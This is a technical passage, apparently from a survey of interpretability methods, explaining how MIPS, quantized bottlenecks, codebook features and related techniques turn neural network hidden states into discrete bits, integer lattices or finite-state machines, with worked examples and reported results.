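The variables have lost no information. The latest number is 480 − c − d, the previous one is b + d − 472, and the other three can be recovered in the same way, also with whole-number coefficients. So MIPS had decoded the hidden states correctly, but its variables were five mixtures of the inputs when it could have used the five inputs themselves.

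The appendix by Michaud and colleagues lists the same tangled rules with different starting values for four of the variables. This makes no difference, although it looks like an error. The new values amount to adding 1 to the oldest remembered number, which the first update discards.

Michaud and colleagues credit the Jordan step with simplifying how the variables feed into one another, and the Toeplitz and de-biasing steps with reducing the number of places where x appears and the number of terms in the output. They add that whether MIPS solved a task sometimes depended on the normalizers. A regression can easily find the linear formulas above in any coordinates, but a non-linear rule that is short in one set of variables may be too long for the search to find in another.

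### Labeling clusters as bits

When the hidden states fall into $2^b$ tight clusters, MIPS treats them as b bits. Sometimes the clusters form a parallelogram, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, where turning on a given bit always moves the state by the same vector. In other cases the clusters look randomly arranged, so their positions don't determine which should be 00 and which 01. MIPS tries every assignment of clusters to bit strings, writes the program for each, and keeps the shortest.

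Four clusters have 4! = 24 assignments, and the number grows extremely fast.

| Bits | Clusters | Assignments | Not counting renamed or inverted bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 | 840 |
| 4 | 16 | about 2.1 × 10¹³ | about 5.4 × 10¹⁰ |

At a million assignments per second, trying every assignment for four bits would take about eight months. Most of these are redundant, because swapping the names of two bits, or exchanging 0 and 1 throughout, gives essentially the same program. Skipping the repetitions would cut the search to about fifteen hours. With five bits, about 7 × 10³¹ assignments would remain even after skipping them, far too many to try. Exhaustive labeling is therefore practical only for two or three bits. MIPS solved the parity of the last two and the last three bits but not the last four. The smallest machine for the last four has 16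 states, and the number of possible assignments may be why MIPS failed.

For two bits, the three assignments that really differ are easy to describe in the binary adder. Its four clusters divide evenly in three ways: by the digit of the sum, by the carry, and by whether the digit and the carry differ. Any two of these divisions identify the cluster. With the digit and the carry as variables, the rules are short (c and d are the incoming bits):

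```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

If b instead records whether the digit and the carry differ, the carry becomes `a ^ b`, and every formula that uses the carry gets longer. MIPS therefore returns the version with a carry, the one taught in school. The lookup table fits all three versions equally well, so MIPS selects this one because its program is shorter. The activations provide no evidence for it beyond the four clusters.

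Choosing the shortest program also can't remove a distinction that the clustering has already made. The "and" network, with its single hidden number, ended up with two bits, a and b. According to the generated rules, the four combinations have these meanings:

| a, b | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 | both inputs are 0, or nothing has been read yet |
| 1, 1 | both inputs are 1 |
| 1, 0 | the inputs differ, and the previous state was 0, 1 |
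| 0, 0 | the inputs differ, and the previous state was anything else |

The program outputs 1 only in the state 1, 1, so it is correct. But it stores some information about the previous pair, which "and" doesn't require. Most likely, the update doesn't completely erase the old hidden number, which leaves two slightly different values for "one of each" that the clustering then separated. The rule for a is a list of six cases joined by "or". Merging equivalent states before assigning labels would reduce the four states to two, and the program to a single bit.

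### Finding an integer lattice

Counters and stored numbers produce too many states for this approach. MIPS instead looks for an integer lattice, writing every hidden state as h = Ak + b, where k is a list of integers. Some lattice points are usually missing because not every combination of integers appears in training.

In one dimension the task is to find the spacing, and the example that Michaud and colleagues give uses the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Measured from the first point, the others lie at 1.5, 4.5 and 6.0. The spacing is the greatest common divisor of these distances, and Euclid's algorithm finds it by repeated division with remainder:

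$$6.0 = 1 \times 4.5 + 1.5, \qquad 4.5 = 3 \times 1.5 + 0.$$

The last nonzero remainder is 1.5, which also divides the distance of 1.5. The points are therefore 1.5k + 0.2 with k = 1, 2, 4, 5. The lattice also includes a point at k = 3, although that value never occurred in the data.

The offset is a matter of convention, since an offset of 1.7 with k = 0, 1, 3, 4 describes the same points. Many constants in the generated programs come from such choices, including the 99 in the program that repeats the current number.

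A missing point can do more damage than it does here. Suppose the recorded states include only 1.7, 4.7 and 7.7. The distances are now 3 and 6, so the algorithm returns a spacing of 3, and the points become k = 0, 1, 2 with no error. A state at 3.2 would need k = 0.5, which the recovered integer variable cannot represent, so the program loses part of what the network can store. This would happen with a network that adds up its inputs if all the recorded inputs were even. The program would be right for even numbers, and the recorded data would contain no evidence that the network can count in ones.

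In two dimensions, a lattice has two basis vectors, and the area of the parallelogram they span plays the same role as the spacing in one dimension. Any two vectors between lattice points span a parallelogram whose area is a whole multiple of that area. MIPS computes the areas for all pairs of vectors, takes their greatest common divisor as the unit area, and looks for two vectors that span a parallelogram of exactly that area.

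Suppose the differences between hidden states include (4, 2), (7, 6) and (1, 3). The parallelogram spanned by two vectors (p, q) and (r, s) has area |ps − qr|. This area is 10 for (4, 2) and (1, 3), 15 for (7, 6) and (1, 3), and 10 for (4, 2) and (7, 6). The unit area is therefore 5, the greatest common divisor of these areas.

No pair has that area yet. To find one, MIPS keeps (1, 3) fixed and applies Euclid's algorithm to the areas 15 and 10, performing the same subtractions on the vectors. This works because, with one side fixed, subtracting one vector from the other also subtracts the corresponding signed areas.

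| Areas | Vectors |
|---|---|
| 15 − 1 × 10 = 5 | (7, 6) − 1 × (4, 2) = (3, 4) |
| 10 − 2 × 5 = 0 | (4, 2) − 2 × (3, 4) = (−2, −6) |

The vector with area 0 is a multiple of (1, 3), so MIPS drops it. The vectors (3, 4) and (1, 3) span an area of 5 and form a basis. In higher dimensions, volumes replace areas and the procedure is otherwise the same. Michaud and colleagues report that it usually needs only a few rounds of Euclid's algorithm.

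Too few observations cause the same problem as before. If the data contained only (4, 2) and (1, 3), the computed unit area would be 10, and the description would omit half of the lattice points.

### The right lattice with different variables

The algorithm could return many other bases, some with very long vectors. MIPS therefore shortens its basis by subtracting whole multiples of one vector from another, which leaves the area unchanged. In the example, (3, 4) − (1, 3) = (2, 1), and then (1, 3) − (2, 1) = (−1, 2). The resulting vectors, (2, 1) and (−1, 2), are perpendicular, so no further subtraction shortens either.

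Suppose, however, that the network had built its states from the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3), using two integers $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$h = a_1\,(2, 1) + a_2\,(1, 3).$$

These vectors also span an area of 5, so they generate the same lattice. Since (1, 3) = (2, 1) + (−1, 2), the same state in the shortened basis is

$$h = (a_1 + a_2)\,(2, 1) + a_2\,(-1, 2).$$

MIPS would recover $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_2$ instead of $a_1$ and $a_2$. The lattice would still be correct, with whole-number coordinates for every state and zero rounding error.

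How much this matters depends on what the program does with the variables. If $a_1$ counts apples and $a_2$ counts pears, the recovered program keeps the total amount of fruit and the number of pears, which is usable. But if the network resets the apple count whenever it reaches 12, the recovered program has to test whether the total minus the pears equals 12, then change the total by the right amount without changing the pear count. Every rule about apples involves both variables. To set the apple count to zero by editing the total, someone would also have to work out how much to subtract.

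No amount of data would single out one basis, because two bases generate the same lattice whenever an integer matrix with determinant 1 or −1 converts one into the other, and in two or more dimensions there are infinitely many such matrices. Michaud and colleagues count a fit as successful if it has integer coordinates and the correct unit volume, and any of these bases meets that criterion. This happened with the tangled program for the last five numbers, whose five variables are related to the five plain inputs by an integer matrix with an integer inverse. By this criterion, the tangled program and one that uses the plain inputs both rest on a perfect reading of the hidden states.

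Preferring short basis vectors is reasonable, but it relies on lengths and angles in the hidden space, which a change of coordinates alters. Whitening the example above, or retraining the network from a different random start, could make a different pair of vectors the shortest. These networks also usually store integers along non-orthogonal directions, which doesn't match the preference for short, nearly perpendicular vectors. Michaud and colleagues report that a small penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1 regularization) sometimes aligned the lattice with the coordinate axes and made it easier to find. Because this penalty acts during training, it can influence which variables the network has.

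### Reading the lattice from the weights

When the update is linear, MIPS doesn't have to infer the lattice from recorded points. Leaving out the constant, and starting from a hidden state of zero, repeated use of the update gives

$$h_t = V x_t + WV x_{t-1} + W^2V x_{t-2} + \dots$$

The inputs are integers, so every hidden state is an integer combination of the vectors $V$, $WV$, $W^2V$ and so on. MIPS calculates these vectors and keeps the longest ones as the basis. For a network that adds the last two numbers, $V$ and $WV$ are clearly nonzero and the rest are close to zero, because the network doesn't retain older inputs.

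This linear lattice finder avoids missing points because it depends on the weights, not on which states occurred. It can also give better variables. In the tangled program for the last five numbers, an input of 1 changes (a, b, c, d, e) by (0, 1, 0, −1, 0) when it arrives. Its effect one step later is (−1, 2, 1, −1, 1), and after five steps the effect is gone. If the five successive effect vectors are used as a basis, the coordinates of a hidden state are the last five inputs. The variables of the tangled program must therefore come from another basis of the same lattice.

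Keeping the longest vectors is a rule of thumb that fails for networks that amplify or shrink their hidden state at each step. For example, a network that reads a binary number with h′ = 2h + x produces the vectors 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 over ten steps. The longest vector is 512, but the hidden states are the whole numbers from 0 to 1,023, so the true spacing is 1. In the network from the previous section that halves its state at each step, the longest vector is 1 and the true spacing is 1/512. The method based on common divisors finds the correct spacing in both cases if enough of the states occur in the data.

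### Noise and the choice of a spacing

Real hidden states lie near lattice points, not exactly on them, and Euclid's algorithm is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose that the four points from before are 1.70, 3.21, 6.19 and 7.70. The distances from the first are 1.51, 4.49 and 6.00, and the algorithm, taking the nearest multiple each time, continues until the remainder is exactly zero:

$$6.00 - 4.49 = 1.51, \quad 4.49 - 3 \times 1.51 = -0.04, \quad 1.51 - 38 \times 0.04 = -0.01.$$

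The fit ends with a spacing of 0.01, the precision of the data. Every point fits such a lattice perfectly, so the integers 0, 151, 449 and 600 give no information about the structure.

MIPS stops dividing once the remainder is smaller than a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the remainder of −0.04 counts as zero and the spacing is 1.51. Errors accumulate with each division, so MIPS also uses only hidden states from a small region to keep the number of divisions low.

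The right threshold and the right size of region vary from network to network. MIPS therefore tries many combinations, with thresholds from 0.001 to 1 and regions that hold between 0.1% and 100% of the data, and fits a lattice for each. It keeps the lattice with the shortest description. For a hidden state X with integer coordinates Z, the description length is

$$\log(1 + |Z|^2) + \log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{AZ + b - X}{10^{-4}}\right)^{2}\right).$$

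The first term is the information needed to write down the integers, and the second is the information needed to correct the remaining error. A finer lattice makes the error smaller but the integers larger. The totals below are for the four noisy points, using natural logarithms and an offset of 1.70.

| Spacing | Integers | Cost of integers | Cost of errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0, 151, 449, 600 | 35.0 | 0 | 35.0 |
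| 1.51 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 5.8 | 24.0 | 29.8 |
| 4.49 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 38.5 | 39.9 |

The criterion selects a spacing of 1.51, the only sensible candidate. It beats the useless spacing of 0.01 by a fairly small margin, because an error of 0.04 is large compared with the 10⁻⁴ in the formula. Refitting the spacing to all four points would bring it closer to 1.5 and widen the margin.

A slightly wrong spacing also causes errors for large integers. If the true spacing is 1.5 and the algorithm uses 1.51, the error grows with each step along the lattice, and a state 76 spacings from the start rounds to 75. Integers this large do occur. The MIPS program for running totals, for example, starts its variable at 884. Such an error puts wrong integers in a few entries of the lookup table and leaves most of it intact, as in the failed task on the difference between absolute values. For that task, Michaud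 and colleagues suggest fitting the lattice on data with a smaller range of values and extending the result to the rest.

MIPS accepts a lattice only if the reconstruction error is below a threshold θ, on a scale where 0 means a perfect lattice and 1 means no structure. The journal version by Michaud and colleagues adds that any θ between 0.01 and 0.1 would yield the same results, so the hidden states were rarely borderline cases on this benchmark. This result doesn't cover the thresholds in the normalizers, such as the 0.7 in the Jordan step. A small reconstruction error also doesn't show that the spacing is right. For example, the points 1.7, 4.7 and 7.7 fit a spacing of 3 with zero error, so they pass at every θ.

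## Learning a discrete code with bottlenecks and codebooks

MIPS searches for bits or integers in the hidden states of a finished network, so it succeeds only if those states already lie near a few points or on a lattice. Another approach is to insert a component that can pass on only a limited set of values and train it to disturb the network as little as possible. This guarantees a discrete code, but the resulting network differs slightly from the original.

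### Quantized bottlenecks

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, applied this idea to recurrent policies, which are networks that choose actions in a game or control task. Their quantized bottleneck is a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Each unit in that layer can take only the values −1, 0 and 1. An encoder E turns the hidden state into B numbers between −1 and 1, rounding turns these into a code, and a decoder D turns the code back into an approximate hidden state:

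$$\hat h = D(\mathrm{round}(E(h))).$$

B units allow $3^B$ codes, which is 81 for four units, 6,561 for eight and about 43 million for sixteen.

Rounding is a problem for gradient descent because a tiny change in E(h) usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. Koul and colleagues used a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator. The network rounds when computing its output, but weight changes are calculated as if rounding returned its input unchanged. Suppose a unit produces 0.4, which rounds to 0, and a larger value would reduce the decoder's error. Training then raises the 0.4 in small steps, and the code stays at 0 until the value passes 0.5, when it switches to 1. The estimated gradient is inaccurate, but it often points in a useful direction.

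The middle value needs some help. The usual activation function, tanh, is steep around zero, so units seldom settle there. Koul and colleagues replaced it with

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x),$$

which has a slope of zero at x = 0. Inputs between about −0.8 and 0.8 then round to 0, compared with −0.55 and 0.55 for tanh.

The whole procedure has six steps.

1. Train a recurrent policy in the ordinary way, run it, and store its hidden states along with the features it computes from each observation.
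2. Train one bottleneck on the hidden states and another on the features.
3. Insert both into the network, so that every hidden state and every feature vector passes through a bottleneck before the network uses it.
4. If performance drops, fine-tune the network to match the probabilities that the original assigned to each action. This was more stable than training it to copy only the chosen action.
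5. Run the discretized network and record each state code, observation code, next state code and action. With p different state codes and q different observation codes, the result is a p × q transition table.
6. Minimize the table by merging states that behave alike, and merge observations that always have the same effect.

Inserting the bottlenecks makes the next code depend only on the current code and the observation code, because no other information gets through. The codes therefore form a consistent partition automatically, but an analyst still has to check whether the discretized network does what the original did. Koul and colleagues judged this mostly by task score, which is a weaker standard than agreement on every action.

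### From many codes to a small machine

Koul and colleagues first tested the method on tasks where the correct machine is known. In one family of tasks, the environment switches among four hidden modes, and the policy must choose the action that matches the current one. In the Amnesia version, each observation reveals the mode. In Blind, the observations are useless, and the policy must count to keep its place in a fixed sequence. Tracker requires both observation and counting. They also used the Tomita grammars, a common benchmark of seven small languages of 0s and 1s. The table shows some of the results.

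| Task | Units in the state bottleneck | State codes used | States after minimization | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 8 | 7 | 4 | 100% |
| Blind | 8 | 13 | 10 | 100% |
| Tracker | 4 | 58 | 50 | 98% |
| Tracker | 8 | 85 | 10 | 100% |
| No three zeros in a row | 8 | 17 | 4 | 100% |
| Even number of 0s and of 1s | 8 | 192 | 115 | 96% |
| Even number of 0s and of 1s | 16 | 316 | 4 | 100% |
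| Difference between 0s and 1s divisible by 3 | 16 | 518 | 11 | 99% |

(The first, second and fourth rows also use eight units for observations, and the third row uses four.)

Whenever accuracy reached 100%, minimization recovered the smallest correct machine, including the four-state machine for strings without three zeros in a row. Most of the codes in use were redundant, like the states that stayed separate in van Rossem and Saxe's parity network, and merging them did not reduce accuracy.

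The eight-unit failure on the language with even numbers of 0s and 1s likely happened because the decoder sometimes returned a slightly wrong hidden state, which led the network to a wrong next state. A shortage of codes can't be the cause, since the language needs only four states and eight units offer 6,561 codes. The wrong transitions are recorded in the transition table as if they were rules. Minimization merges only states that behave alike in every recorded case, so a few mistakes can prevent a hundred states from being merged. In the last row, the original network was only 99% accurate, and the result was 11 states for a language that needs three. In the four-unit Tracker failure, the errors from the two bottlenecks must have added up, because either bottleneck alone gave a perfect score.

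Koul and colleagues then tested their method on six Atari games, where the observations are images and nobody knew what machine to expect. They used 64 or 128 units for the hidden state and 100 or 400 for the observations. The table gives one of the best-scoring settings for each game.

| Game | Original score | Score with bottlenecks | States before minimization | States after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
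| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 | 3 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 | 24 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 | 6 |

Scores didn't drop in four of the games. In Breakout, inserting the bottlenecks cut the score to 32 points, and fine-tuning raised it to only a little over half of the original. Koul and colleagues traced the losses in Breakout and Space Invaders to rare situations that the bottlenecks reproduced badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first board, but the discretized policy doesn't press it and the game times out. Training an autoencoder to minimize average error does little to preserve a situation that makes up a tiny share of the data, even if half the score depends on it.

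### What a small machine can hide

The Pong machine has one state for each of its three actions, and a given observation always leads to the same state, whatever the current state is. Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy needs no memory. In Bowling and Freeway, by contrast, they found that the machines follow a fixed sequence of actions that does not depend on the observations.

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) examines such machines before minimization to find decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. One Pong machine had 383 states and no decision points. Its minimal version had three states, all of them decision points. In Boxing, minimization reduced a machine with 1,274 states and no decision points to one with 19 states, all decision points.

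So minimization can create a dependence on the screen. A made-up policy that takes four actions (left, left, right, left) shows how. It passes through four states and sees a different image at each step:

| State | Action | Image | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | A | 2 |
| 2 | left | B | 3 |
| 3 | right | C | 4 |
| 4 | left | (end) | |

Each state has only one successor, so the images don't affect the transitions. But states 1, 2 and 4 share an action and never receive the same image, so no recorded case prevents merging them. The merged machine has two states, "left" and "right". From "left", image A leads to "left" and image B leads to "right". A reader of this smaller machine would conclude that the policy responds to the images and uses almost no memory.

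The minimization method that Koul and colleagues used, published by Paull and Unger in 1959, is meant for tables with missing entries, and it can fill a gap in whatever way lets it merge more states. The Pong machine's 383 states and 369 observations give 141,327 possible entries, and a policy that follows one path through a deterministic game fills very few of them. The screen and the number of steps taken also largely determine each other in such a game, so the records fit a policy that reads the screen without memory about as well as one that counts steps and ignores the screen. More recordings of the same game wouldn't show which policy the network uses. That would require an experiment, such as showing the network an image from a different moment.

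Danesh and colleagues deleted the branches at each decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the policy down the most common branch instead. They kept a deletion if the score did not drop. In all seven deterministic Atari games they studied, they could remove every decision point without lowering the score, including all 102 in one Space Invaders machine. Policies trained with a different algorithm gave the same result.

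In one of their Pong machines, such a branch chose among three loops of actions at the start of each round, based on a tiny difference in the ball's position between even and odd rounds. The network did respond to the screen, but its response made no difference to the score. Someone who highlighted the pixels that influenced the choice would have seen the ball and naturally taken the choice for strategy.

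Any deterministic game that can be won can be won with a fixed sequence of actions, which makes the pruning result less surprising. Danesh and colleagues accept this but reply that a network needn't have learned such a sequence. But in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing with random variation, pruning removed only 11 of 195 decision points in one machine and 19 of 249 in the other. The second machine scored 205 before minimization and 147 after. Merging equivalent states shouldn't change the score, so new landings probably reached combinations that were missing from the recorded table and that minimization had filled in wrongly.

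### Codebooks

A ternary bottleneck builds its codes from separate units. A codebook is instead a learned list of whole vectors. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, inserted codebooks into transformers. For each activation vector a, the codebook calculates the cosine similarity with every code vector,

$$\mathrm{sim}(a, c_i) = \frac{a \cdot c_i}{|a|\,|c_i|},$$

picks the k most similar codes, and replaces a with their sum. Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the activation is (3, 1). With k = 1 the output is (1, 0), and with k = 2 it is (1, 1). The activation (6, 2) gives the same outputs, since cosine similarity depends only on direction. Any information that the network had stored in the length of the vector is gone.

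With k = 1, a codebook of 10,000 codes can produce 10,000 different vectors. With k = 4, even a codebook of 2,000 codes allows about 660 billion combinations. A larger k loosens the bottleneck but gives a reader more codes to interpret at once.

Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with the codebooks in place. The training loss combined the usual prediction error with a term that keeps the chosen codes close to the activations they replace. Training only the codebooks, with the network's weights fixed, gave significantly worse results. A good codebook therefore partly describes the original network and partly reflects changes fine-tuning made to the network to suit the codebook.

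Their controlled experiment used sequences from a random machine with 100 states, each with ten equally likely successors. A small transformer received each state as two digits, so states 18, 0 and 39 appeared as 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. It had to work out the states from the digits and predict what came next. They put codebooks either on the attention heads alone or on both the attention heads and the feedforward blocks, which process each position separately.

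| Codebooks on | Active codes (k) | Codebook size | Loss | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 1.179 | 96.8% |
| Attention | 1 | 2,000 | 1.180 | 96.4% |
| Attention and feedforward | 1 | 10,000 | 1.269 | 63.7% |
| Attention and feedforward | 4 | 2,000 | 1.204 | 76.3% |
| Attention and feedforward | 16 | 20,000 | 1.183 | 91.5% |
| Attention and feedforward | 128 | 20,000 | 1.178 | 95.8% |

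Tamkin and colleagues analysed the model in the third row, which has one active code per codebook. In its last three feedforward layers, they found codes that reliably activated for a particular state and others that did so for a particular digit within a state. Code 2543 in one layer, for example, was active on the 0 of state 40. Each layer had only 128 neurons for 686 possible pairs of state and digit, so the codebook separated features that overlapped in the neurons. As detectors of single states, the codes had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron at the same recall.

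When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the codes for one state with those for another in all the feedforward layers, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the successors of the new state. Replacing the code in a single layer had a much smaller effect. The model therefore keeps copies of the current state in several layers, and a program extracted from it would have to treat the codes from those layers as one variable.

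However, the model with the clearest codes also performs worst in the table. Over a third of its transitions are invalid, compared with about 3% for the original. Its loss rises by only 8%, which understates the damage. An analyst who wants a program that behaves much like the original network would need the 128-code version, and 128 active codes are much harder to read than one.

The language models show the same trade-off. The fairest baseline is a model fine-tuned on the same text without codebooks.

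| Model | Baseline loss | Attention codebooks, k = 8 | Best codebook version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, children's stories | 1.57 | 1.66 | 1.57 (feedforward, k = 100) |
| 24 layers, Wikipedia articles | 2.41 | 2.74 | 2.55 (attention, k = 64) |

The larger model has 410 million parameters. A 160-million-parameter model without codebooks reached a loss of 2.72, so adding codebooks with eight active codes raised the loss about as much as cutting the parameter count by three-fifths. A feedforward version with k = 100 had an even higher loss of 3.03.

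In these models, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on more than half the words in a passage, and found some that seemed to track its topic. When they forced the football codes to be active in the Wikipedia model, the share of generated texts about football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% with one code changed per codebook, and to 95% with all eight replaced. This is good evidence that the codes influence the topic, but weaker evidence about what a code stands for, since one that seemed to track fighting could be active on the word "the" and not on "quarrel" next to it.

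### Choosing the number of memory states in advance

The number of units in a ternary bottleneck only loosely controls the number of states. In the language with even numbers of 0s and 1s, going from 8 units to 16 multiplied the possible codes by 6,561, but the number in use rose only from 192 to 316. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) lists this exponential growth in possible codes as one of three weaknesses of quantized bottlenecks, along with the inaccurate straight-through gradient and the lack of random memory updates. The paper deals with partially observable problems, where the agent sees only part of the situation and has to remember the rest.

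They replace rounding with a choice among N memory states, where the analyst sets N. The network computes a score $p_i$ for each memory state, adds random noise $g_i$, and divides by a temperature τ:

$$m_i = \frac{e^{(p_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(p_j+g_j)/\tau}}.$$

If two noisy scores are 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.99995 and 0.00005, which practically selects the first state. Training gradually lowers the temperature, so the network starts with a blend of memory states, which gradient descent can adjust smoothly, and ends close to a single state. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so picking the state with the largest noisy score is the same as drawing a state at random with the intended probabilities.

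Hudák and colleagues build the table by feeding every combination of memory state and observation through the trained network and recording the probabilities of each action and each next memory state. The table therefore has no missing entries for a minimizer to fill, though the network's outputs for combinations that never came up in training are still guesses. A model checker, a program that analyses every possible course of events, can then calculate exactly how well the controller performs.

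In a pursuit problem with 314,000 states, the original recurrent policy reached its target with an estimated probability of 0.85. A controller with three memory states had a verified probability of 0.84, while a leading planning program that works directly from the model found a controller whose probability was 0.58. The planner did better on one of the smaller problems. Even with three memory states, the controller's full table has about 474,000 rows, because the pursuit problem has 158,000 possible observations. Most of the controller's behavior lies in how it responds to each observation.

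This method trains a second network on the observations and actions of the first, without using the first network's hidden states. The second network's memory states may therefore group histories quite differently from the original network's hidden states. This doesn't matter if the goal is a controller with a guarantee, but it means that the controller can't be used to identify the original network's variables.

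### Discrete phases with continuous control

Robot control combines phases, such as reaching and grasping, with movements that need precise real numbers. In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) discretize only the phases. They cluster the features that a vision network computes from camera images and joint positions, and each cluster becomes a symbol. A recurrent network then summarizes the history of symbols and actions as a vector.

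They build an automaton from these vectors with a modified version of L\*, a classical algorithm that learns automata by testing what happens after particular input sequences. A fixed set of recordings doesn't allow such tests, so the modified version looks up similar histories instead. It starts with one recorded history, finds others whose vectors have a cosine similarity to it above a threshold, and checks which vectors came next. A next vector that isn't similar to any known state becomes a new state, and the search continues until no new states appear.

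Each transition stores the average of the recorded actions, and another network adds a correction based on the current state and the camera image. In a simulated task of inserting a peg, a policy built on an expert's visual features succeeded 85.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the expert. Discretizing the phases barely lowered the success rate here because the precise movements never passed through the discrete code.

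The automaton explains less than its diagram suggests. In a block-stacking task, it branches after the robot grasps a brick, but the rule for choosing a branch is inside the correction network. That network chooses the movement, and the next image shows which branch the robot has taken. Pan and colleagues say that their states satisfy consistency by default, but the automaton stores transition probabilities, which would be unnecessary if each state and symbol had only one successor. Different vision networks led to different automata for the same task, so the phases depend partly on the encoder.

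### Labels and integers

These methods all produce discrete states, but a formula search can do much more with integers from a lattice, which have an order and a size, than with codebook indices, which are only names. Code 2544 in a codebook has no special relation to code 2543.

Suppose a network adds up twenty digits, so that the total lies between 0 and 180. With a lattice coordinate, the update is one line:

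```
a = a + x
```

With one label per total, there are 181 labels and ten possible digits, so the update is a table with up to 1,810 rows. The table stops at 180 because no label exists for 181, while the line of code works for any total.

An analyst can sometimes recover the order of the labels. In this example, the analyst can start from the label for zero and repeatedly follow the transition for the digit 1. This visits the labels in numerical order, so renumbering them restores the addition. The analyst can also look up the vectors behind the labels and fit a lattice to them. Neither method is guaranteed to work, because codebook training does not reward even spacing.

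Cosine similarity makes counts especially hard to encode. If a network stores a count as the length of a vector in a fixed direction, the vectors for 1, 2 and 3 all point the same way and receive the same code. If it stores the count n as (1, n), the directions for 1 and 2 differ by 18 degrees, but those for 10 and 11 differ by only half a degree. Fine-tuning could move the counts to better positions, but the codebook would then describe a representation the original network didn't have.

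| Code | Example of a value | What formulas can use | Values missing from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice coordinates | (12, 3) | sums, differences, comparisons | have a place on the lattice |
| Ternary bottleneck | (−1, 0, 1, 1) | tests of single units, tables | are valid codes of unknown meaning |
| Memory state, or codebook with k = 1 | 2543 | tables and branches | have no label |
| Codebook with larger k | {12, 857, 1903} | tests for single codes, tables | may be new combinations of known codes |

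Adding the units of a ternary code has no useful meaning, since a count of 5 could be encoded as (0, 1) and a count of 6 as (−1, −1). Koul and colleagues treat each complete code as a single symbol when they extract a machine. A codebook with several active codes comes closer to separate program variables. With two active codes (k = 2), one could represent the digit in an adder and the other the carry, whereas k = 1 needs a separate code for every combination of digit and carry. The analyst would have to test whether the codes actually separate the variables this way.

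A label is the right choice for some variables. A robot's "grasp" phase is not one more than its "reach" phase, so an integer code could lead a formula search to find meaningless arithmetic. A program might well need both, with a label for the current mode and an integer for how long it has lasted.

### How many codes to use

Having too few codes usually worsens performance, but so do poor training and a badly fitted decoder. Hudák and colleagues separated these causes in a task where the gap between the original policy and the extracted controller widened as the policy improved. They removed the discrete layer from the imitating network and retrained it with continuous memory. The gap disappeared, so the limit on memory had caused it. The same comparison would help with any bottleneck, because if the gap remains with continuous memory, adding codes won't close it.

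A shortage can also go unnoticed in average performance, as with the fire button in Breakout, so it helps to compare the discretized and original networks separately in rare situations.

As with clusters, surplus codes do little harm as long as minimization can merge the duplicates, but codes so specific that they seldom recur are a problem. Danesh and colleagues saw this in Atari games with added randomness, where different episodes passed through largely different sets of states. They couldn't tell whether the discretization caused this or whether the policies had stored many separate sequences. An analyst can detect the problem by counting the distinct codes as more runs are added, much like counting hidden states at increasing string lengths, and by checking how often new runs reach empty entries in the table.

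The similarity threshold used by Pan and colleagues affects the number of states, as code size does. A strict threshold splits phases into many states, while a lenient one lumps them together. The success rate was highest at an intermediate threshold, and they acknowledge that the resulting structure is sensitive to such settings.

A practical approach is to increase the code size until performance stops improving, then minimize the machines from several sizes and compare them. For five of the seven Tomita grammars, bottlenecks of 8 and 16 units led to the same number of states. In Space Invaders, the four settings that Koul and colleagues tried gave 8, 12, 12 and 6 states. These counts depend too much on the bottleneck for any of them to be treated as the number of states in the policy.

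## Turning the discrete states into code

Once MIPS has assigned bits or integers to the hidden states, the update f and the output g become tables of whole numbers. Finally, MIPS looks for a short formula for each variable and puts the formulas into a loop. It handles bits and integers differently, and this accounts for much of what it could and couldn't solve.

### Binary addition

The binary adder's four clusters give a digit (a) and a carry (b). With the two incoming bits, c and d, they allow sixteen combinations. The old digit has no effect on the next state, so eight rows describe both updates:

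| Carry b | Input c | Input d | New digit | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Michaud and colleagues fit such tables with a procedure they call Boolean regression. It starts from a formula that always exists, the disjunctive normal form, which has one clause for every row whose result is 1. For the new digit, that formula is:

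```
next_a = (not b and not c and d) or (not b and c and not d) \
      or (b and not c and not d) or (b and c and d)
```

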